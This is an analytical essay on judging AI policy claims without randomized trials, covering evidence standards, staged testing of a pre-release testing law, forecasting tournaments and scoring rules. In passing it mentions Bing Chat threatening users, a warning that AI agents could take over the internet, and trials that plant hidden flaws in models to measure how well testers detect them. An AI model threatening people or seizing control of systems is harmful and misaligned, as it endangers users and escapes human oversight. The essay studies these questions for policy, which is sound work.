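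With so few companies, the natural analysis is a randomization test. The researchers begin by assuming that slowing makes no difference to anyone. If so, each company would have had the same number of incidents in either group, and they can calculate the gap that every possible draw would have produced. The p-value is the share of draws with a gap at least as large as the real one. The number of draws is:

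(6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

The real draw is always one of the 20 possible draws, so the p-value can never be lower than 1/20, or 5%. If the slowed companies had 1, 2 and 3 incidents, the p-value would be 1/20 whether the others had 4, 5 and 6 or 400, 500 and 600.

Researchers usually want a p-value below 5%, so even this perfect result would just miss. The figure is also one-sided because it counts only draws in which slowing looks beneficial. A test that allows for the possibility that slowing does harm must also count the mirror-image draw, which doubles the minimum p-value to 10%.

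Nvidia mainly makes chips. Without it there are five companies, and slowing two of them gives only ten possible draws.

| Who slows down | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 countries | 2 | 50% |
| 2 of 5 companies | 10 | 10% |
| 3 of 6 companies | 20 | 5% |
| 4 of 8 companies | 70 | 1.4% |
| 5 of 10 companies | 252 | 0.4% |

A trial would need at least ten companies to have any chance of meeting the 0.5% standard that Kelly and colleagues propose for new claims about AI.

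These are the best possible results. With six companies, the p-value reaches 5% only if every slowed company does better than every company that wasn't slowed. If outcomes follow a bell curve and slowing improves them by 2 SD, nearly eight times the gain from the AI tutor in Sierra Leone, this would happen about 62% of the time. Other statistical tests can produce smaller p-values, but they rely on assumptions about how outcomes vary that can't be checked with only six observations.

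METR could learn from only 16 programmers because it randomized their 246 tasks, not the programmers. AI companies could copy this by tossing a coin each month to decide whether to train slowly or at full speed, which would create an enormous number of possible draws. But one programming task usually has little effect on the next, whereas a company could spend a slow month planning and then catch up. Any safety improvement it made in a slow month would also protect people in the fast months that followed. Comparing slow months with fast ones would therefore miss much of the effect.

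More units would help, but they wouldn't remove selection bias. Structural adjustment involved dozens of countries and hundreds of loans, and economists still couldn't agree on whether it raised growth, mainly because countries didn't borrow at random. A study of slowing AI would have far fewer units and, without random assignment, the same bias. Its outcome would also be harder to measure than growth, because there are no official annual statistics on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

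### How much evidence is enough?

Governments must therefore decide how much weaker evidence is enough to justify action. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts too early may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. The danger of entrenchment deserves the extra emphasis because flawed methods can stay in use long after experts reject them, as when World Bank economists kept using the financing gap model after academic economists had largely abandoned it.

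Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. This is a reasonable rule for laws that are expensive and hard to repeal. Plausible beliefs often turn out to be wrong, as those about flip charts and microcredit did, and a law that restricts AI on a mistaken theory could do far more harm than buying flip charts that go unused. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year.

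Bommasani, Singer and colleagues drew on historical cases, modelling and simulations as well as observed harms for *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested. They note that medicine often gives priority to randomized trials, but think the science of AI is too immature for such a narrow standard. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, likewise counts theory and simulation as rigorous evidence if the methods are transparent, replicable and sound.

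The nuclear example is convincing because the prediction rests on physics that scientists have tested in many other ways. No comparable theory predicts how China would respond to an American slowdown. A prediction about China's response is more like Rosenstein-Rodan's argument about the shoe factory, which was coherent but depended on how a great many people would behave.

Casper and colleagues worry that demanding a high standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from being produced. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. If a government won't require disclosure until it has evidence of danger, it may wait indefinitely for evidence that only disclosure would produce. A company with a successful product, like the advocate in Pritchett's model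 whose programme already has funding, has more to lose than to gain from an honest test.

Their solution is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since those rules produce knowledge.

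They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. The California report recommends many of the same measures, so the two sides disagree less than the argument over "evidence-based policy" suggests.

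Slowing frontier training is one of the harder cases. Of the five principles Amodei has proposed for legislation, three cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and are mostly about process. The other two would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances, and the argument that rules produce knowledge supports them much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

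Casper and colleagues may also expect too much from documentation. India's District Primary Education Program collected plenty of data but couldn't show what effect it had because it lacked a comparison group. Incident reports could similarly show that AI agents are causing more trouble each year without showing whether a slowdown would help.

They are also suspicious because industries have often called for more research to delay regulation, and they cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The dangers were real in all four cases, so these examples show that the tactic exists but not how often early alarms are false.

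They also criticise the 2024 essay because, by their count, five of its 17 authors had commercial ties that it did not disclose. This is a good reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Companies also don't seem to dominate every source of evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on potential American AI rules and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. However, their study doesn't cover private lobbying or company-funded research.

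A fixed standard such as 95% confidence is the wrong test for a decision like this, because it ignores what each mistake would cost. Suppose a slowdown costs $100 billion. There is a 30% chance that it prevents $500 billion of damage, and a 10% chance that it adds the same amount by letting a careless rival take the lead. The expected gain is:

(0.3 − 0.1) × $500 billion − $100 billion = 0

In this example the slowdown exactly breaks even. If the numbers were slightly more optimistic, a government could rationally choose it without being close to certain, but it would still have to estimate both chances. The decision to continue at full speed depends on the same estimates, and nobody has tested that policy in a trial either.

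### Should economists guess?

Governments in poor countries need advice on AI before good evidence exists, and many of the advisers have a financial interest in what they recommend. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution* (Hanney, 2026), Oliver Hanney of VoxDev, which publishes summaries of development research, points out that the World Bank may be a government's lender, AI companies want future revenue and consultancies sell expensive systems. Hanney thinks none of them has a reason to tell a government to avoid borrowing for data centres, fix its electricity supply and wait a few years for cheap models, though that might be the best advice.

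He expects development economists to run many useful trials of AI tools. But he fears that the results will be out of date by publication, and that trials can't answer the larger questions, such as which industries will employ people if AI takes over call centres and other service exports. He wants economists to publish informed predictions when they are 70 to 80% confident, rather than wait for the 90 to 95% they expect of an academic paper. He argues that staying silent leaves the debate to people "less likely to be right."

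That last assumption, that economists have an advantage, is open to question. In METR's first trial, economists misjudged AI's effect on experienced programmers about as badly as machine learning experts did. This was one narrow question, though, and economists may do better on trade or employment.

Supporters of trials can make the stronger objection that development economics has already tried informed speculation. Able economists developed the big push and the financing gap model by reasoning carefully about large questions, and the trial movement was partly a reaction against such advice. Hanney concedes that economists had good reasons to retreat from grand theories, but replies that governments will make these decisions anyway, and that if economists don't offer a guess, governments will usually rely on someone else's.

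His proposal would at least make advisers admit uncertainty, which they did not have to do when they used the financing gap model to tell lenders how much aid a country needed. But "70% confident" means little unless the prediction specifies an outcome and a date. Hanney ridicules AI 2027, a widely read forecast published in 2025, for predicting an end to poverty by 2029 even in the scenario where humanity later dies out. The forecast may well be wrong, but anyone will be able to check it because it gives a date.

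## What can score an AI strategy claim when no trial is possible?

Large claims usually depend on smaller ones, and some of the smaller ones are easy to test. Bates and Glennerster, for example, recommended breaking an anti-poverty programme into the steps by which it should work. Sceptics can also ask a strategy's supporters to record forecasts, or compare its results with its stated targets and with results in places that chose other rules. These methods are all weaker than a trial, and each is worth using only where a bad claim could fail it.

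### Testing the links

Supporters of mandatory independent testing before release have to believe five things:

- the law leads to tests that companies would not otherwise have allowed;
- the tests find hazards;
- developers act on what the tests find;
- their changes reduce harm;
- development does not move to places without the law.

If Massachusetts adopts its testing requirement, researchers could use public records to compare how many of the new models were independently tested in the year before the law took effect and in the year after. Some companies already invite outside testers, so only the increase should be attributed to the law. This comparison could clearly disprove a prediction that the law will double the share of models tested.

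A trial could measure how often tests find hazards. Researchers would build hidden flaws into some models, mix these with sound ones, and give them all to testers who don't know which are which. With 40 flawed models, the estimated detection rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 20%. A low rate would be more informative than a high one, because planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

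The same trial should count false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are hazardous, and the tests flag half of those and 10% of the safe ones. The testers will raise 25 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a developer who ignores a warning will usually be right.

A regulator could check whether developers act on findings by keeping a register and recording what the developer had done about each one after 90 days. Action can't be assumed, because American cities kept only 27% of the new letters and emails they had tested themselves. The regulator could also demand a written reply to a random half of the findings, to test whether the demand changes what developers do.

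Showing that the changes reduce harm is harder. A second team of testers can check whether a hazard is gone, and an uplift study can check whether the altered model still helps people do something dangerous. Neither measures harm in the world, where the worst outcomes happen too rarely to count reliably.

Relocation may take years, so a claim about it needs a deadline. A supporter of the law might predict that no more than one of the ten largest developers will move its training abroad within three years. If the supporter keeps extending the deadline after companies start to leave, nobody can score the claim.

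### What one result can change

In an invented example, 100 hazardous models would each cause one unit of harm without the law. Each probability below assumes that the links above it have held.

| Link | Probability |
|---|---|
| The law leads to an extra test | 80% |
| The test finds the hazard | 50% |
| The developer acts on it | 75% |
| The change removes the hazard | 80% |
| Development stays where the law applies | 90% |

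0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.22

The law makes about 22 of the 100 models safe, although four of its five links looked strong. If a trial with planted flaws showed that tests find only 20% of hazards, the total would fall to about 9. Perfect compliance with the law would raise it only from 22 to 27. Researchers with money for one study should therefore probably spend it on measuring the detection rate, because they are least sure of that number and a plausible result would change the total most.

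This calculation assumes that a test which misses a hazard does no damage. But a developer may drop other precautions once a model has passed, and customers may trust it with more important work. In the next table, a hazardous model is assumed to cause 20% more harm if it has passed a test.

| | Tests find 50% of hazards | Tests find 20% of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that the law prevents | 21.6 | 8.6 |
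| Hazardous models that pass | 36 | 57.6 |
| Extra harm from false reassurance | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Net harm prevented | 14.4 | −2.9 |

With the weaker tests, the law does more harm than good. It would break even if a pass added 15% to a hazardous model's harm, compared with 60% for the better tests. Researchers could study this link too, by showing company security staff the same description of an AI model, telling half of them, chosen at random, that it had passed an independent test, and asking which precautions they would take before using it.

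Tests of separate links are better at exposing a bad claim than at confirming a good one, because good results at each link wouldn't prove that the law works. Someone who checked only whether Kenyan teachers used and liked their flip charts would have declared the charts a success, but test scores did not rise.

### Guessing the results of trials

When nobody has tested a link, a government needs someone to estimate the probability that it holds. Economists have studied how accurate such estimates are by asking people to predict the results of experiments.

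*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) used an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did a simple task under 18 conditions. Some conditions varied the pay, and others used motivators such as comparison with other workers. The researchers gave 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast the other 15. The experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results. It was typically wrong by 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for an individual expert, and was more accurate than 96% of the individuals. Averaging five experts' forecasts achieved much of this improvement.

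The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to predict best, but professors with more citations were, if anything, slightly less accurate, and so were full professors compared with junior ones. Online workers were much worse than the experts at predicting the size of the results, but as a group they ranked the conditions slightly better. A government that consults one famous adviser about a policy would probably do better to average the views of five less famous ones.

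That was one experiment on one task, but *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results available. The forecasts came from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions of their results in advance. Forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the studies found, much as METR's programmers expected AI to save them time, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate, and the platform's own summary describes high confidence as a warning sign.

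DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts to correct for this optimism, and giving more weight to forecasts from people who have been accurate before. For example, if past forecasts were on average twice the true effect, a new forecast of 0.2 SD becomes 0.1 SD.

In another comparison, however, expertise mattered. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. This fits the earlier finding that experts are better than other people at judging how large an effect will be.

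Forecasts also stop people from calling a result obvious afterwards. McKenzie and Miguel, in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?*, describe three development studies that surprised the forecasters. Programmes to discourage dangerous migration from The Gambia had smaller effects than experts expected. In Sierra Leone, the best way of paying health workers and their supervisors was not the one most forecasters had picked. Housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect on some main outcomes and a negative effect on others.

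### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

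The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and reports 70%, can expect an average score of:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Reporting 100% instead would give 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) divides the score into calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has perfect calibration but no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

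### How well did people forecast AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to have an answer. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

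| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition maths | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score, if each were a yes-or-no question | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups did much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' answers would have given this set of results a chance of about 3 in 100,000. But the questions were closely related, because faster progress in AI makes all four results more likely, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake about the speed of AI progress than of four separate mistakes.

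The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median forecast was more accurate than most individual forecasts, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who claim special insight into AI should therefore have to predict better than such a rule, not just better than chance.

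Later AI forecasts have been more accurate in some areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very rapid progress.

| | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
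| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Their forecasts were closest on some of the benchmarks (standard tests of what AI can do) and worse on AI's effects in the world. This is a serious weakness for AI strategy, which is mostly about those effects. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

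The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026 it asked them how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and less than three weeks later METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

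LEAP also shows how much a score depends on the wording of the question. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. LEAP collected those answers in August and September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). A year later, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026).

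The forecast's Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16, which looks good. But if the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, a 60% chance over about 15 years implies only a 6% chance in the first year. The same belief would have scored 0.94² = 0.88 on the question "Will this happen within a year?"

Benjamin Todd published his own AI forecasts in March 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This counts slightly in the leaders' favour, but when a technology moves faster than most people expect, the boldest forecasters will score well even if they are bold about everything.

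### From next year to the end of the century

Accuracy in forecasting near-term AI progress has not so far shown who is right about AI's long-run dangers. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risks, including extinction, was close to zero. Epoch AI's results were similar. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

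Short-run accuracy may still be useful, but it can't yet settle the argument, because the accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about the distant future as much as everyone else did. More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030.

Evidence from other subjects also gives some reason for caution. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied economic forecasts for 89 countries and found that forecasters overreact to news more in their longer-term forecasts. If the same is true of AI, a dramatic incident will move people's estimates for 2050 further than it should, even if they have learned to judge next year sensibly. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts on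 some of the most consequential subjects were systematically biased.

The Brier score works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year, and it happens once in 50 years. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%.

correct forecaster: (49 × 0.02² + 0.98²) ÷ 50 = 0.0196

complacent forecaster: (49 × 0² + 1²) ÷ 50 = 0.0200

Before the disaster, the complacent forecaster has the better score. After half a century and a disaster, the two forecasters' scores are almost the same. A logarithmic scoring rule would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty once the event happened, but that doesn't help a government that has to choose an adviser beforehand.

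AI may at least make short-run forecasts much cheaper. In Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, although the superforecasters' most recent predictions were from 2024. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions resolved so far are the shortest-term ones. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells human forecasts. A regulator could still use such systems to estimate the probability of hundreds of small steps that a strategy depends on, such as a company fixing a reported flaw within 90 days.

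### What happens if we slow down?

A strategy question is about two possible futures, only one of which will happen. The same is true of any conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if something else does. For example, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected the American economy to grow 3.5% a year if AI progress were rapid, compared with 2.5% overall. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance in 2030. If progress isn't rapid, nobody will be able to score the 3.5% forecast.

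Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. If governments are more likely to order a slowdown when the situation is already alarming, catastrophe could be more likely in cases with a slowdown than in cases without one, even if a slowdown halves the risk in any given situation.

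| | Calm situation | Alarming situation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 10% | 80% |
| Risk without a slowdown | 2% | 20% |
| Risk with a slowdown | 1% | 10% |

Most slowdowns happen in alarming situations and most calm situations have none, so the correct conditional forecasts are:

risk if there is a slowdown = (0.07 × 1% + 0.24 × 10%) ÷ 0.31 ≈ 8.0%

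risk if there is no slowdown = (0.63 × 2% + 0.06 × 20%) ÷ 0.69 ≈ 3.6%

A reader would conclude that slowing down more than doubles the risk, when it actually halves it. This is the hospital problem that Easterly described in structural adjustment, and it affects honest forecasts as badly as it does regressions. One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin flip decides whether the slowdown happens. They would then have to estimate the slowdown's effect, but nobody could check their answers because no coin will be flipped.

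Forecasts can also change what they predict. Amodei's worry that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months has a date, which helps in scoring it. But if companies respond by improving their security and no takeover happens by September 2027, the warning may look wrong even if it was correct when he gave it.

Forecasts are therefore more useful for parts of the argument over slowing AI than for its conclusion. Amodei and Lifland, for example, could each write down how likely they think China is to agree to formal talks within a year of an American offer, and what they would conclude if it did or didn't. China's answer would show which of them understands its government better on that point, but not whose strategy is safer.

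### Holding a policy to its own targets

Easterly compares adjustment lending with its lenders' objectives because an institution that has stated a target in advance can't blame a bad result on unobserved shocks or a researcher's choice of control variables. The World Bank did badly by this standard, and in 1998 it acknowledged "a long legacy of failed adjustment lending" in countries with no domestic support for reform.

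However, a policy can work well and still miss its target. If a law is meant to halve AI incidents and the use of AI triples, incidents may rise anyway. A target for incidents per million users would be fairer. Targets can also be too easy, so it helps if a policy's opponents have a say in them before it begins.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, shows what this might involve. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended such a reporting system, partly because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm.

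During 2027, anyone will be able to see whether the summary appears and how many incidents it contains. The number will be easy to misread. If 40 incidents occur in one year and companies disclose a quarter of them, the public hears of 10. If a reporting law then cuts incidents to 30 but raises disclosure to 80%, the public hears of 24, and the law seems to have made AI more dangerous.

Scoring the reporting first would be better. A supporter might predict that by the end of 2028 companies will be reporting at least 80% of critical incidents on time. The state could check this by comparing its own list of reported incidents with one compiled by journalists and outside researchers. Suppose the state's list for the year has 30 incidents, the outsiders' list has 20, and 12 are on both. The state's list then contains 12 ÷ 20 = 60% of the incidents the outsiders found. If it also contains 60%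 of the incidents they missed, there were about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 incidents in total, and the prediction of 80% has failed.

Large incidents are likely to be on both lists, so the true share is probably below 60%. The state would also have to make the comparison itself or let someone else see its records, because outsiders can't match incidents in an anonymised summary.

We would learn little about the law's effect on harm by comparing California with a state that has no such law. Companies usually sell the same model in both states, so a change they make for California also protects people in Texas. A synthetic control built from several states without the law would have the same problem.

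Release dates are easier to compare. If some places require testing and others don't, researchers could record when each company released the same model in each place. If supporters had promised delays of under a month and the typical delay was six months, the promise would score badly. Companies may hold back a model for other reasons, such as privacy law, so researchers would also want release dates from before the testing rule. The comparison could show how long the rule delayed releases, but not whether the delay made anyone safer.

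### When people work for the score

Scoring can itself do harm, because people tend to work on whatever they know the score measures. The Kenyan teachers who could win prizes for exam results put their extra effort into exam preparation. A law judged by the number of tests may produce many low-effort tests. Researchers may also drop a hard question about long-run risk for an easier one they can answer soon, just as Ravallion feared that economists would study whatever they could randomize.

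Forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) share part of this worry. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they argue that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because people learn slowly whether they were right and good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Epoch AI gives an example of the second problem from its own survey. RE-Bench, a benchmark meant to track how well AI can do AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do the whole job.

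But people also chase easy measures when nobody is scoring them, as the World Bank did when it listed amounts of assistance as its accomplishments. An AI company or regulator that sets no targets in advance can still boast about how many safety staff it has or how many reports it has published, and it can pick the most flattering figure afterwards.

The researchers exposed the problem with the teacher prizes by also checking how often teachers came to school and following pupils' scores after the programme ended. To protect a testing law in a similar way, researchers could change the planted flaws every year so that testers can't train for them, and judge the law on hazards fixed as well as tests completed.

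This defence is weaker for the largest risks. If everyone scores well on the measurable links but the important danger lies elsewhere, there may be no chance to discover it in a later survey. Supporters of a strategy should therefore also say which parts of their argument they can't score. If they can't name any result in the next few years that would make them less confident, a government should treat their advice as a judgement, even if it includes many numbers.
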